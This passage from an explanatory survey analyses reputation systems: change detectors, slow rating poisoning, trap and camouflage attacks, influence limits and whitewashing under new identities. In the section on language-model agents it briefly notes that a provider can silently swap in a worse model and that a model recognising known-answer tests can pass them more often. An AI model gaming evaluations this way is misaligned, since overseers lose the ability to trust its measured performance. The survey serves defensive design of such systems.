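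Running both tests side by side covers a short time scale and a long one, so the designer doesn't have to guess which is needed. To keep the combined false alarm rate at one in 10,000 acts, the designer can allow each test one in 20,000. That raises ln γ by 0.69 and the first-order delays by only about 7.5%.

Another remedy is to replace the unknown rate with the one that best fits the data so far. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe this approach for sequential tests in general, and Li and Wang (2014) applied a version of it to simulated networks in a paper on agent reputation. The fitted rate adjusts to whatever rate the attacker chooses, but it also fits chance runs of failures, so the limit has to be higher.

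A steady decline is harder to model than a sudden drop, because the failure rate at each act depends on when the decline began. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) shows that a single running sum is not enough in this case. The test has to consider each possible starting point separately, so the paper limits the search to a recent window to keep the computation manageable.

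The simple test still does fairly well against the slide described earlier, in which the failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points every 100 acts. By a rough calculation, a test for a 4% failure rate with the lower limit raises an alarm after about 1,500 acts, when the failure rate has reached about 3.5% and there have been about a dozen extra failures.

### A baseline that follows the decline

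The test also needs a normal rate p₀, which differs between honest agents. If the system estimates this rate from each agent's own recent record and keeps updating it, a slow enough decline becomes part of the baseline. When the baseline is the average of the last 1,000 acts, the same declining agent's failure rate can climb from 2% to 20% without ever exceeding its baseline by more than about half a percentage point.

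The remedy is to freeze the baseline after an initial period. This period must be long, because estimating a 2% failure rate to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 acts. An attacker can also fail deliberately during this period to obtain a lenient baseline, though its rating suffers meanwhile. A frozen baseline also penalises an honest agent that takes on harder work, unless someone reviews the alarm and approves a new baseline.

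A common baseline for the whole market avoids the long calibration and makes it hard for any one agent to influence the estimate. However, it lets the best agents decline the most before they are detected. With a common failure rate of 2%, an agent that used to fail 0.5% of the time can quadruple its failures and still look normal.

### Too few ratings, and failures nobody reports

Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, tests change detection on data from Bitcoin-OTC, a site where bitcoin traders rate each other. The network has 5,881 traders, and the median trader has received two ratings. Butt replaced 20% of the traders with simulated adversaries that followed one of eight strategies, and used the same baseline of 90% positive ratings for every trader. The test was set to detect a drop to 70%, with an alarm threshold of 3 on the CUSUM statistic.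 Reaching that threshold takes at least three negative ratings, so the test cannot flag a trader who has received only two ratings.

Between 19% and 59% of the adversaries, depending on their strategy, received enough ratings to trigger an alarm. Among these, the median number of ratings was 3 for on-off attackers and 18 for adversaries that falsely gave honest traders negative ratings.

More ingenious statistics can't do much about this. An adversary that behaved honestly 70% of the time got positive ratings at about that rate. With two ratings per trader, the best one can do is to flag everyone with at least one negative. By Butt's figures, that catches 51% of these adversaries, but 60% of the traders it flags are honest. The result has an F1 score (a combined measure of how many culprits a test catches and how many of those it flags are guilty) of about 0.45, which Butt gives as the ceiling.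 (Butt's theorem describes a stricter rule, which flags a trader only when guilt is more likely than not. With two ratings that rule would score only about 0.16, so the published ceiling appears to come from the more lenient one.)

After an alarm, Butt's system triples the weight of negative ratings, halves the weight of positive ones and caps the trader's rating at 0.30. It ranked a randomly chosen honest trader above a randomly chosen adversary 74.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for an ordinary moving average. The gain is modest, and the adversaries in the test didn't adapt their behaviour. Butt acknowledges that an adversary that watched its own rating and held back would be harder to catch.

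The alarm is also permanent. At the test's settings, an honest trader with 10% negative ratings would trigger it after a little over 200 ratings on average. This hardly matters on a site where most traders have two ratings, but it would exclude the busiest honest sellers on a large market.

Unreported failures also slow detection. Suppose the true failure rate rises from 2% to 4%, but buyers notice only 30% of failures, the same share as for lies in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's standard settings. The recorded rate then rises from 0.6% to 1.2%, and the first-order delay grows from 1,160 acts to about 3,900. False reports can lengthen the delay even more. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) finds that a single compromised sensor can make the delay grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm.

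Random audits help because the agent can't tell which acts the operator will check. An inspector who checks a random tenth of acts and recognises every failure would catch the jump to a 50% failure rate after about 70 acts. Catching the rise to 4% would take 11,600 acts by the first-order formula, so auditing a tenth of acts is mainly useful against large declines that victims can't see. To catch small declines, the operator has to audit far more acts or concentrate on those where a failure does the most harm.

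### When a different agent takes over the name

Trust systems usually handle a change of owner or software by letting trust fade with time. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) does this for transport systems, in case a once-reliable sensor has degraded. But fading trust on a schedule discards good evidence about agents that haven't changed and is a slow way to respond to those that have.

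*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) considers networks in which language-model agents delegate work to one another. Each agent publishes a description of its abilities that includes its model version. Mittal proposes that when the version changes, the old evidence about the agent should expire and the agent should have to demonstrate its abilities again. Descriptions would also expire after a set period, thirty days in Mittal's example. An agent could demonstrate its abilities through tasks whose answers the caller already knows, or through an independent evaluator who publishes reproducible results.

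The proposal is conceptual, and Mittal reports no test on a live system. Its main weakness is that the provider declares the version. Mittal notes that a provider can silently swap the model behind an unchanged description, and a provider with a good record has an incentive to do so when the new model is cheaper and worse. A provider with a bad record would have an incentive to announce a new version if that restored the newcomer rating. A safer rule would start the new version at the lower of the old rating and the newcomer rating.

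Full expiry also discourages honest updates. At ρ = 0.01, a provider would need 92 good acts after every update to climb again from a newcomer's 0.5 to 0.8, so it might put off even an update that fixes a fault.

Partial expiry reduces that burden. Suppose an agent has 980 good acts and 20 bad ones under the plain beta estimate. If the system cuts both counts to a tenth when the version changes, the rating stays near 0.97. If the new version then fails half the time, the rating falls below 0.8 after about 60 acts, compared with about 600 without the cut.

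Known-answer tasks can catch a replacement model before it does any real work, but only if it is much worse than the model it replaces. A model that fails half the time has about one chance in 1,000 of passing ten such tasks. One that fails 4% of the time passes all ten about two times in three, and a model that recognises the tests can pass more often. The operator still has to monitor the agent's ordinary work with a change detector to catch small declines and undeclared swaps.

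## Slow poisoning by the raters

Raters can mislead a change detector by submitting false reports. In February 2004, a software error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the real names of some book reviewers. Many of the reviews came from the books' authors and publishers, or from competitors. Sun and Liu recount this episode in *Security of Online Reputation Systems* and add that small companies sell better reputations to merchants on the Chinese retail site Taobao.

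A false rating is easy to spot when it is far from the others. If most buyers give a seller 0.9 and one gives him 0, the market can discard the 0. A patient liar therefore gives him 0.85, waits until the seller's overall rating has dropped a little, and then gives a slightly lower one.

### Filters for unfair ratings

Most filters discard reports that are far from the majority's. The beta filter, for example, fits a beta distribution to each rater's reports about an item and rejects the rater if the item's overall rating falls in either tail. The designer chooses the size of the tails. Smaller tails reject fewer honest raters with unusual opinions but let more false reports through.

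Sun and Liu describe a test with real people as attackers. The test used genuine ratings of nine similar flat-panel televisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Contestants controlled up to 50 accounts and tried to raise the scores of two televisions and lower those of two others. They submitted 252 valid attacks. The table shows how far the false ratings moved the scores on average, over all the attacks and over the 20 that did the most damage to each method.

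| Method | All attacks | 20 strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no filter | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| Beta filter | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Four detectors of unusual periods | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| The same detectors plus a trust score for each rater | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The beta filter reduced the average damage by a tenth and did nothing against the strongest attacks. Sun and Liu's own detectors did better because they also use the timing of the ratings. They check for a sudden rise in the number of ratings per day, a jump in the average, a change in the spread of scores, and patterns that independent raters wouldn't produce. But Sun and Liu acknowledge that detectors of sudden change miss an attacker who moves a score from 4.0 to 4.1 and then to 4.2.

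### What it costs to drag a rating down

Suppose raters submit reports between 0 and 1, and the system accepts a report only if it is within d of the current rating. A seller has a rating of 0.9, which he deserves, and an attacker wants to lower it to 0.5. If d = 0.05, the system rejects a report of 0.5 but accepts one of 0.85. The accepted report lowers the rating slightly, and the range of acceptable reports moves down with it. The attacker does best by submitting every report at the lower edge of that range.

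Each false report then lowers the rating by d times the weight of the report. If the rating is a plain average of n past reports, the next report has a weight of 1/(n + 1), the one after that 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i false reports the total shift is

D = d(1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)) ≤ d ln(1 + i/n)

and the attacker therefore needs at least

i = n(e^(D/d) − 1)

reports to shift the rating by D. In a moving average, every new report has the same weight ρ and moves the rating by ρd, so the attacker needs only

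i = D/(ρd)

The table uses d = 0.05, with 100 past reports for the plain average and ρ = 0.01 for the moving average, so both averages start with a memory of about 100 reports.

| Shift wanted | Plain average, nothing forgotten | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49 reports | 40 |
| 0.05 | 172 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 639 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 5,360 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 298,000 | 800 |

The plain average and the moving average respond differently because of the attacker's own reports. These accumulate in a plain average and make it harder to move, but in a moving average they lose their influence over time, as all reports do.

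Long memory also helps a seller who plans one last betrayal, but poisoning a plain average over 1,000 reports takes ten times as many reports as poisoning one over 100. A designer who makes the system forget quickly to catch such sellers therefore makes it easier for false raters to poison. At ρ = 0.1, a shift of 0.4 takes only 80 reports.

The protection is weak against small shifts, though. An attacker can get a seller rated 0.81 excluded from a market with a threshold of 0.8 by shifting the rating just over 0.01, which takes nearly the same effort under either rule. Narrowing the filter helps more than lengthening the memory against shifts this small, but it also discards more honest reports.

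(The calculation assumes graded reports. With plain good-or-bad reports, a single honest complaint about a seller rated 0.9 is already 0.9 away, so the filter would have to compare each rater's average over several reports.)

### The same result for intrusion detectors

Computer scientists first proved these growth rates for anomaly detectors, which protect a network by learning what normal traffic looks like. A centroid detector represents each request to a web server as a point, tracks the mean of the points it has accepted, and rejects any request more than a fixed distance from that mean. An attacker can send harmless-looking requests at the edge of the accepted region until the mean has moved close enough to a malicious request for the detector to accept it.

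Nelson and Joseph showed in 2006 that the number of requests grows exponentially with the distance if the detector remembers everything, according to Kloft and Laskov's *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010). Kloft and Laskov proved that the number grows only in proportion to the distance if the detector remembers a fixed number of points. Their formulas are the ones above, with d as the radius and 1/ρ as the number of points remembered.

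The theorems assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, and can add data but not alter existing data. They also assume that the detector starts from clean data, that the radius never changes, and that all new data come from the attacker. The last assumption is the most pessimistic, since honest raters normally keep reporting.

Kloft and Laskov therefore also consider an attacker who supplies only a share ν of the data. The rating then stops moving where the false reports pull it down as strongly as the honest ones pull it up:

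νd = (1 − ν)D, and therefore D = dν/(1 − ν)

If a fifth of the reports are false and d is 0.05, the rating never moves more than 0.0125 on average, however long the attack lasts. Without a filter, the same raters could pull a rating of 0.9 down to 0.72 by reporting 0 every time. So the filter helps against a minority. Neither the length of the memory nor the update speed affects where the rating stops.

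The formula holds only while the system still accepts honest reports. Suppose honest raters all report exactly 0.9. If most reports are false, the rating eventually drops below 0.85, and from then on the system discards the honest reports as too far from the current rating. With 60% false reports and ρ = 0.01, this happens after about 165 false reports. Lowering the rating from there to 0.5 takes another 700, so the honest raters have raised the number of false reports the attacker needs from 800 to only about 865.

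In practice, honest opinions differ, and a filter with d = 0.05 would discard many of them from the start. If honest reports are spread over 0.3 on either side of the true value, d has to be about 0.3 too, and a fifth of the raters can then shift the rating by at least 0.075. They can shift it a bit further because the system starts to discard the most favourable honest reports as soon as the rating drops.

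*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, a longer paper by Kloft and Laskov (2012), deals with this by adding a limit on false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a share α of the honest data, the operator assumes an attack is under way and restores an earlier, safe state. With 5% false data and α = 1%, the largest average shift is 0.063 radii, compared with 0.053 when the detector accepts all honest data. A market could also treat a rise in discarded reports as a warning, but it would have to investigate some of them to find out which side was lying.

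The limit on an attacker with a small share of the data also held up well in a test on real traffic. The 2010 paper used 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and 69 attacks of 20 kinds. For one of these attacks, the formula gave 15.2% as the share of traffic the attacker would need. In a simulation, the attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%.

Across all 20 kinds, the attacker needed a share of between 5% and 15%. This is low because the malicious requests were already close to the boundary, at most 0.18 radii outside it. Anyone trying to push a borderline seller below a threshold is in a similar position.

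### When the filter discards the truth

A filter that compares reports with the current rating also discards true reports of a sudden betrayal. Suppose a seller with a rating of 1 starts to cheat everyone. His victims report 0, which is outside the filter's range of 0.05, so the system rejects every complaint and his rating stays at 1. Without the filter, his rating would have fallen below 0.8 after three frauds at ρ = 0.1.

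Buchegger and Le Boudec's design avoids the worst of this, because it accepts surprising reports from raters with a good honesty rating. A market could also hold outlying reports and review them once several unrelated buyers make the same complaint.

Slow poisoning gives the filter nothing to discard, but it still shifts the rating from its earlier level. Sun and Liu therefore use a version of the cumulative-sum test that adds up how far each report departs from a fixed earlier average, minus a small allowance for noise.

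If the attacker supplies all the reports in the example with d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, a test with an allowance of 0.025 and an alarm limit of 1 would detect the attack after 31 reports, when the rating would have dropped from 0.9 to about 0.885. An attacker mixed in with honest raters would take longer to detect.

But a seller whose service gets worse triggers the same alarm. Sun and Liu assume that an item's quality is stable, which is reasonable for a television but not for a seller. Their method then looks for groups of accounts with similar rating patterns among those that rated the item during the suspicious period. In another contest, people used fewer than 30 accounts to lower one product's score. When 20 of the accounts were malicious, the method identified 92% of them with a false alarm rate of 4%, compared with 67% and 57% for the beta filter.

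Correlated ratings are good evidence of coordination when the accounts have rated many of the same items. They are less useful against an attacker whose accounts have few other rated items in common, and customers who had the same real problem may also give similar ratings.

### Raters who tell the truth first

If a system rates how honest its raters are, dishonest raters have a reason to report truthfully until the system trusts their reports, and only then start to lie. Researchers call this a camouflage attack, and it is an on-off attack on the rater's own honesty rating.

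Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, conclude that camouflage is far from the most harmful thing a rater can do. They measure harm by how little a user learns from the reports about what the rater observed. Observations are equally likely to be good or bad, so a report that is certainly true carries one bit of information and a report chosen by coin toss carries none. The calculation assumes that the user makes the best possible use of the reports and knows the attackers' strategy and the share of honest raters, but not which raters are honest.

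The harm an attack does depends on whether the user can later check if a report was true. The table applies their formulas to a case where 80% of raters are honest and each rater gives ten reports. It shows how many of the ten bits the user receives on average.

| What the dishonest raters do | User can't check past reports | User can check them perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Always lie | 2.8 bits | 9.3 bits |
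| Tell the truth five times, then lie five times | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| Mix truth and lies at random | 5.3 | 7.3 |

Knowing a rater's history doesn't help a user who can't check the reports, so five true reports only make the attack less harmful. If she can check them, she soon recognises a rater who always lies and can reverse its reports. She loses only 0.7 bits in total, no matter when the lying starts, because she doesn't know at first which kind of rater she is dealing with.

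Random mixing does more harm to this user because she can't reverse a report without knowing whether it is a lie. In the worst attack on her, each dishonest rater chooses with equal probability from every possible sequence of truths and lies except the completely honest one.

Wang and colleagues also studied users who can check past reports with limited accuracy. In their numerical results for two and five reports, the most harmful raters never started out more likely to tell the truth than to lie. They also found that once half of the raters are dishonest, liars can make the reports worthless to users who can't check them. Liars can do the same to users who check perfectly only if the honest share of raters is no more than 1/2ⁿ for n reports, which is less than one in a thousand for ten reports.

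Despite these results, a market still has to guard against camouflage. Real systems usually give a known liar less weight rather than reversing its reports, so a rater who always lies soon loses all influence, while one with a long record of true reports can get many lies counted. The measure also treats every report as equally important, so it greatly understates the harm done by a rater who is honest about ten phone cases and lies about one house.

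### Making honest raters look like liars

An attacker can also raise its own accounts' honesty ratings while lowering those of honest raters. *RepTrap* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that does this in any system that judges raters' honesty by whether they agree with the majority.

The attacker looks for good items with only a few ratings and has its accounts rate them as bad until these accounts outweigh the honest raters. The system then marks the items as bad, raises the honesty ratings of the attacker's accounts for agreeing with that result, and lowers those of the people who rated the items correctly. Yang and colleagues call these items traps. After setting enough of them, the attacker turns to the item it really wants to discredit.

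A small example shows how the advantage builds up. Suppose the system weights each report by the plain beta estimate of the rater's honesty. An honest rater who has agreed with the majority four times has a weight of 5/6, or 0.83, and a new account has 0.5. If two such honest raters have praised a file, their combined weight is 1.67, so four new accounts with a combined weight of 2.0 can get it marked as bad. Each new account then rises to 0.67, and each of the two honest raters falls to 0.71. The four accounts now have a combined weight of 2.67, which is enough to outvote three honest raters with weights of 0.83 each on another file.

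According to Sun and Liu, attackers in one case study needed 4 accounts and 18 false reports to get an item marked as bad when they used traps, and 7 accounts and 25 false reports when they built up the accounts' honesty ratings by telling the truth about other items.

They also report a simulation based on a real file-sharing network, with 1,000 honest users, 100 good files and 50 malicious accounts. The attacker tried to get the most popular file marked as bad. If the accounts just lied about that file, they had to start within two days of its publication, before too many honest ratings had arrived. Accounts that first rated other files honestly did better. But when the attack started so late that this approach worked only 10% of the time, traps still worked 60% of the time.

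In their overview of defences, Sun and Liu say that majority filters and honesty ratings help this attack, and that limiting the number of accounts stops it. They also list searching for correlated accounts as effective, but the contest that tested this involved a single product, so it is weak evidence that the search works against traps spread over many items.

A simple precaution would be to leave honesty ratings unchanged until an item has, say, 20 reports. The attacker could supply most of those itself, but for a file with two honest ratings it would need 18 accounts instead of four. However, honest raters of obscure items would earn no credit. The precaution would also only make a false majority harder to create, not prevent one, because the system would still have no evidence about the items except the raters' reports.

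### Paying raters in influence

In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) proposed an algorithm for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict how much a user will like an item. The algorithm evaluates raters by outcomes rather than by agreement.

Resnick and Sami's 2008 letter, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, explains how influence limits work. Ratings of an item arrive one after another, and each changes the prediction for a particular user. If the user later rates the item, the system checks whether each change moved the prediction closer to or further from that rating. It keeps a running balance of the good and harm each rater has done. On the next item, it limits how far the rater can change the prediction, so that if the change turns out to be wrong, the harm won't exceed the rater's balance plus a small starting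 allowance, c/n. No account can therefore do more net harm than c/n, and an attacker with n accounts can't do more than c in total.

This example, which does not come from the paper, measures harm by the squared error of the prediction. If n is 100 and c is 1, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.01. The prediction for an item is 0.5, and a new rater says that the user will like it. The system moves the prediction only to 0.51. If the user does like the item, the rater earns about as much as it risked, so its allowance nearly doubles. After eight such correct ratings, its allowance is large enough to move a prediction from 0.5 to 1.

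An attacker gains nothing from small lies under this scheme, because the system measures the harm they do, not their distance from the current rating. To move one prediction from 0.9 to 0.5, whether in one step or in hundreds, an attacker has to risk a total of 0.24, the whole starting allowance of 24 new accounts. If the user then likes the item, all 24 lose their influence. An account that camouflages itself by first telling the truth can do more harm later, but only as much as the good it did before, plus 0.01.

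The user's own ratings are the algorithm's only evidence of which changes were improvements, so if she never rates anything, no rater can earn influence over her predictions. Raters must also earn influence separately for each user, or for each group of users who get the same recommendations. Resnick and Sami say that safely combining evidence from several users is still an open problem.

They also mention selection bias, which could matter a great deal for warnings. If a rater warns that a seller is a fraud and the user stays away, the user never finds out whether the warning was true, so the rater gets no credit for it, and a false warning would go unpunished. A market could reduce this problem by inspecting a random sample of the sellers that buyers avoid.

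The guarantee covers only each rating's immediate effect on the prediction. An attacker might enter a harmless-looking rating that causes the algorithm to misread later ones, and this indirect damage doesn't count against the attacker's balance. Resnick and Sami consider the threat more serious here than in financial markets, because anyone who knows the algorithm can work out how it will respond. The possible damage probably depends on the algorithm. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) found that common methods relying on the users most similar to the target can be easy to manipulate, while methods they call linear are relatively robust.

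The protection loses some information from honest raters, since the system largely ignores their first reports. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c. In the example, cutting the allowance from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number of correct calls a rater needs from 8 to 11. That seems a small burden on a film site where people rate hundreds of titles, but on a site where most people leave two or three ratings, hardly anyone would ever gain much influence.

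Resnick and Sami also prove that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows with the logarithm of n/c. This happens because it takes many reports to tell an informed rater from one who guesses at random, and until then the system has to limit the influence of both. The loss grows without limit as the number of accounts an attacker can open does, so a recommender that could withstand any number of false accounts would have to ignore everyone.

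## Whitewashing: leaving a bad record behind

A rater whose account has lost its influence, or a seller whose rating has collapsed, can whitewash by opening a new account. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, retell a newspaper story about a woman who claimed to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved on to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her. When the reporter last heard of her, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

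### When a new name pays

An agent does better under a new name when

V(newcomer) − c > V(r)

Here V(r) is what the agent can expect to earn from now on with its present rating r, V(newcomer) is what it can expect to earn with no record, and c is the time or money needed to get a new identity. On many websites, c is the few minutes it takes to register another email address. Friedman and Resnick point out that eBay let members change their names and carried the old comments over, but a member could escape those comments by registering again.

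Take a threshold of 0.8 and an agent with 100 good acts and 100 bad ones. Under the plain beta estimate its rating is 1/2, the same as a newcomer's. But the old identity needs 303 good acts to reach the threshold, because (101 + 303)/(202 + 303) = 0.8, while a new one needs three, because (1 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 0.8. (Someone has to deal with the agent in the meantime, perhaps in small sales or with payment on delivery. The example assumes that buyers offer these terms to newcomers and offenders alike. If they refuse known offenders altogether, the case for a new name is even stronger.)

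Each bad act in the record adds four to the number of good acts needed to return to a rating of 0.8, and each good act subtracts one. Starting again under a new name therefore takes fewer good acts when the record has fewer than four good acts for every bad one. For example, a seller with 100 good acts and 30 bad ones has a rating of 0.77, well above a newcomer's, but needs 23 more good acts to reach 0.8, while a newcomer needs only three.

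If reports arrive at once, a seller with 100 good acts on his record will hardly ever fall far below the threshold. His 25th bad act takes him below it, and he then needs three good acts to reach it again, whether he keeps his name or takes a new one. But if he makes ten sales a day and reports arrive 14 days late, he can cheat at least 140 buyers before anyone stops him. He would then need 463 more good acts under his old name.

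A designer can make newcomers start with a lower rating. Suppose an identity with n good acts and no bad ones is rated (n + 1)/(n + 10). Newcomers then start at 0.1, as if each had arrived with eight bad acts, and need 35 good acts to reach 0.8. This also slows honest newcomers. An honest newcomer whose acts go wrong 5% of the time needs 47 acts on average to reach 0.8, compared with four under the plain estimate.

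The stricter start reduces the temptation to offend in the first place, but it doesn't make the old name more attractive to someone who has already offended. The agent with 100 bad acts now needs 335 good acts to recover, so a new name still saves it 300. Suppose a trusted seller earns $5 per sale, earns nothing until he is trusted, and values a dollar from his next sale at 99 cents today. His trusted name is worth $500 to him, while a new name is worth $485 under the plain estimate and $352 under the stricter one. Committing fraud and then changing names therefore costs him $15 under the plain estimate and $148 under the stricter one, plus whatever the new identity costs.

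When identities are easy to replace, a trust system is limited in how much it can punish offenders. However harsh the penalty, they can lose no more than the effort or money needed to get a new identity, plus whatever disadvantages the system imposes on newcomers.

### The first few observations

The table compares the two ways for the agent with 100 good acts followed by 100 bad ones to regain trust. Newcomers start at 0.5 except under the stricter estimate.

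| Rule | Good acts needed under the old name | Under a new name | Saved by whitewashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, no forgetting | 303 | 3 | 300 |
| Beta, no forgetting, stricter start | 335 | 35 | 300 |
| Beta, β = 0.99 | 122 | 4 | 118 |
| Beta, β = 0.9 | 19 | 4 | 15 |
| Moving average, ρ = 0.01 | 125 | 92 | 33 |
| Moving average, ρ = 0.1 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Moving average, rises at 0.01 and falls at 0.1 | 161 | 92 | 69 |

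The beta estimate with β = 0.99 and the moving average with ρ = 0.01 both have a memory of about 100 acts, and an offender needs nearly the same number of good acts to recover under either. But a newcomer needs only 4 good acts to become trusted under the beta estimate, compared with 92 under the moving average. The beta estimate gives the first observation a large weight because there is no earlier evidence, so one good act raises the rating from 0.5 to 0.67 at any forgetting factor. The moving average gives the first act the same small weight as every later one, so the rating rises only to 0.505. Whitewashers benefit when the first few good acts raise a new identity's rating quickly. Memory length matters to them mainly because it affects how long the old identity would take to recover.

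The less a system forgives, the more an offender gains by leaving and returning under a new name. With a moving average that falls ten times as fast as it rises, a new name spares the offender 69 good acts, compared with 33 when the average rises and falls at the same speed. Under Salehi-Abari and White's rule, each offence permanently raises the penalty for the next, so a repeat offender has almost no way to recover its reputation and a strong reason to change names. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) therefore lists the asymmetry between gains and losses among the measures that work only if identities are not free.

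Offenders in a market will keep their old names, and the evidence attached to them, only if they can regain trust with roughly as many good acts as the market requires of newcomers.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick ask how much cooperation a community can sustain when members can change names freely. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each period. If both players cooperate, each gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gets 2. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player can take a new name at the start of any period without paying a fee, and nobody can tell her from a true newcomer.

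If names were permanent, a light punishment would be enough to deter cheating. Suppose the others refuse for one period to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated. A cheat gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next period, provided she is still there. If she can change her name freely, she avoids the loss by coming back as a newcomer, because everyone treats newcomers well.

The community could threaten to stop all cooperation after any act of cheating, and a new name wouldn't help the cheater because the punishment would fall on everybody. However, Friedman and Resnick assume that players sometimes make mistakes, such as hitting the wrong key, or that a few enjoy causing trouble. A single such act would end all cooperation. Suspending cooperation temporarily doesn't solve this, because in a large population such an act occurs in almost every period.

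The convention that survives is one in which newcomers pay dues. When a veteran in good standing meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes doesn't. A cheat who changes her name has to go through this again. She is still in the game next period with probability 1 − α. If she then meets a veteran, which also has probability 1 − α, the dues cost her 2. If she meets another newcomer they cost her 1, because under her old name she could have collected dues herself. If veterans demand dues with probability q, the expected cost of a new name in a large population with few mistakes is

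q(1 − α)[2(1 − α) + α] = q(1 − α)(2 − α)

Cheating gains her 1, so the smallest q that deters it is 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)). With α = 0.1, which means an average stay of ten periods, veterans have to exploit newcomers 58% of the time.

The dues lower the average payoff per period from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), which is 0.995 when 1% of players leave each period, 0.947 when 10% leave and 0.857 when 25% leave. The loss grows with turnover because there are more newcomers to mistreat.

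Friedman and Resnick then prove that no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) does much better. In any equilibrium, a veteran must expect a sufficiently higher future payoff than a newcomer, or she would cheat and start again. The least wasteful way to create that difference is for veterans to take from newcomers. Each time a veteran refuses a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, which opens a gap of 3 for a total loss of 1. A slow start, in which newcomers deal only for small stakes, is more wasteful because nobody receives what the newcomers miss.

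In a large population, a rule that spares newcomers only when nobody cheated in the previous period would rarely spare them, because mistakes happen all the time. One more act of cheating hardly adds to the number of mistakes, so the community's treatment of newcomers can't depend noticeably on what any one player did, and a player who considers cheating knows this.

The theorem requires a population that is large relative to the error rate and an accurate public record. It also assumes that players don't know when they will leave, so it doesn't address the exit problem. Cheating in this game gains a player no more than one honest exchange is worth, so an occasional refusal in a single period is enough to deter it. Deterring a seller who can take $5,000 for goods he never ships would require much heavier dues.

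In practice, newcomers' dues take several forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, and new sellers who have to accept lower prices. When people trade cards for the game Magic by post, the trader without a reputation sends first and risks getting nothing back.

### Strangers in file-sharing networks

Peer-to-peer networks have a milder version of the same problem, in which the offence is free-riding (downloading without sharing). *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, by Feldman and Chuang, summarises a model in which peers differ in generosity. Each peer contributes if her generosity exceeds the current burden of contributing, which falls as more peers contribute. If peers are too selfish on average, the network collapses.

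A network can prevent free-riding by giving free-riders worse service, but those who can change names escape the penalty unless it falls on everyone who joins. In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2006) conclude that penalising all newcomers works in many scenarios and seriously harms performance only when turnover is high. Friedman and Resnick's formula is consistent with this finding, although it comes from a different game.

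*Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) simulated three policies toward strangers. In each download, the recipient gained 7 and the provider lost 1. At the start, a third of the peers helped everyone, a third helped no one, and a third reciprocated, helping each peer according to how much it had given relative to what it had taken. The free-riders changed names after every transaction.

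When the reciprocators always helped strangers, cooperation failed completely. When they always refused strangers, cooperation did well as long as all peers could consult a common record of who had helped whom. It broke down when each peer knew only how others had treated her, because the reciprocators never gave each other the initial help that reciprocity needs to get started. In further runs, refusal failed even with a common record if the population started with no peers who helped unconditionally.

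Their third policy adapts to experience. A peer helps a stranger with probability p/c, where p is the number of services strangers have recently provided and c the number they have consumed. The peer keeps only the ratio and rescales the two counts to add up to 10 before each update, so that recent conduct counts most. If the counts start equal, ten free-riding strangers in a row reduce the next stranger's chance of help from 100% to 24%. This is the same arithmetic as a moving average with ρ = 1/11, so each peer in effect keeps a single trust rating for all strangers.

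With a common record, this policy did as well as refusal until about 10% of the peers were leaving in each round, and it did much better than refusal when peers had only their own experience. But a joint rating for strangers is open to the same attacks as any other rating. An attacker could send well-behaved strangers first and exploit the goodwill afterwards, or send free-riders so that peers refuse honest newcomers. The simulation included neither attack. Friedman and Resnick's theorem also suggests that the generosity can't last among fully strategic players, because treating strangers well makes whitewashing profitable again.

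*The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, by Feldman and Chuang, derives a limit on how often peers can help strangers without losing to whitewashers. In its evolutionary model, successful strategies spread, and players with a common record compete against whitewashers who never help. The whitewashers always win if the other players help strangers at least half the time. Below one half, the honest players can win, but they also refuse many honest strangers. The limit of one half depends on the assumption that half of the honest players start with a good record. Under the model's formulas, a different starting share would change the limit.

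### What an old name is worth

A seller who abandons his name gives up any premium buyers would have paid for it. Cabral and Hortacsu describe a field experiment in which Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had an experienced eBay seller offer identical postcards under his real name and an assumed one. A profile with 2,000 positive comments and one negative earned 8% more than a profile with ten positive comments and no negatives.

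An 8% premium can be a large part of a seller's profit. Suppose an item sells for $108 under the old name and $100 under a new one. If a quarter of the higher price is profit, as in Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, changing names reduces the profit per sale from $27 to $19. A fraud under the old name brings in $81 more than an honest sale, so a seller who cheats once and then changes names must make eleven sales at the lower price before he is worse off than if he had stayed honest.

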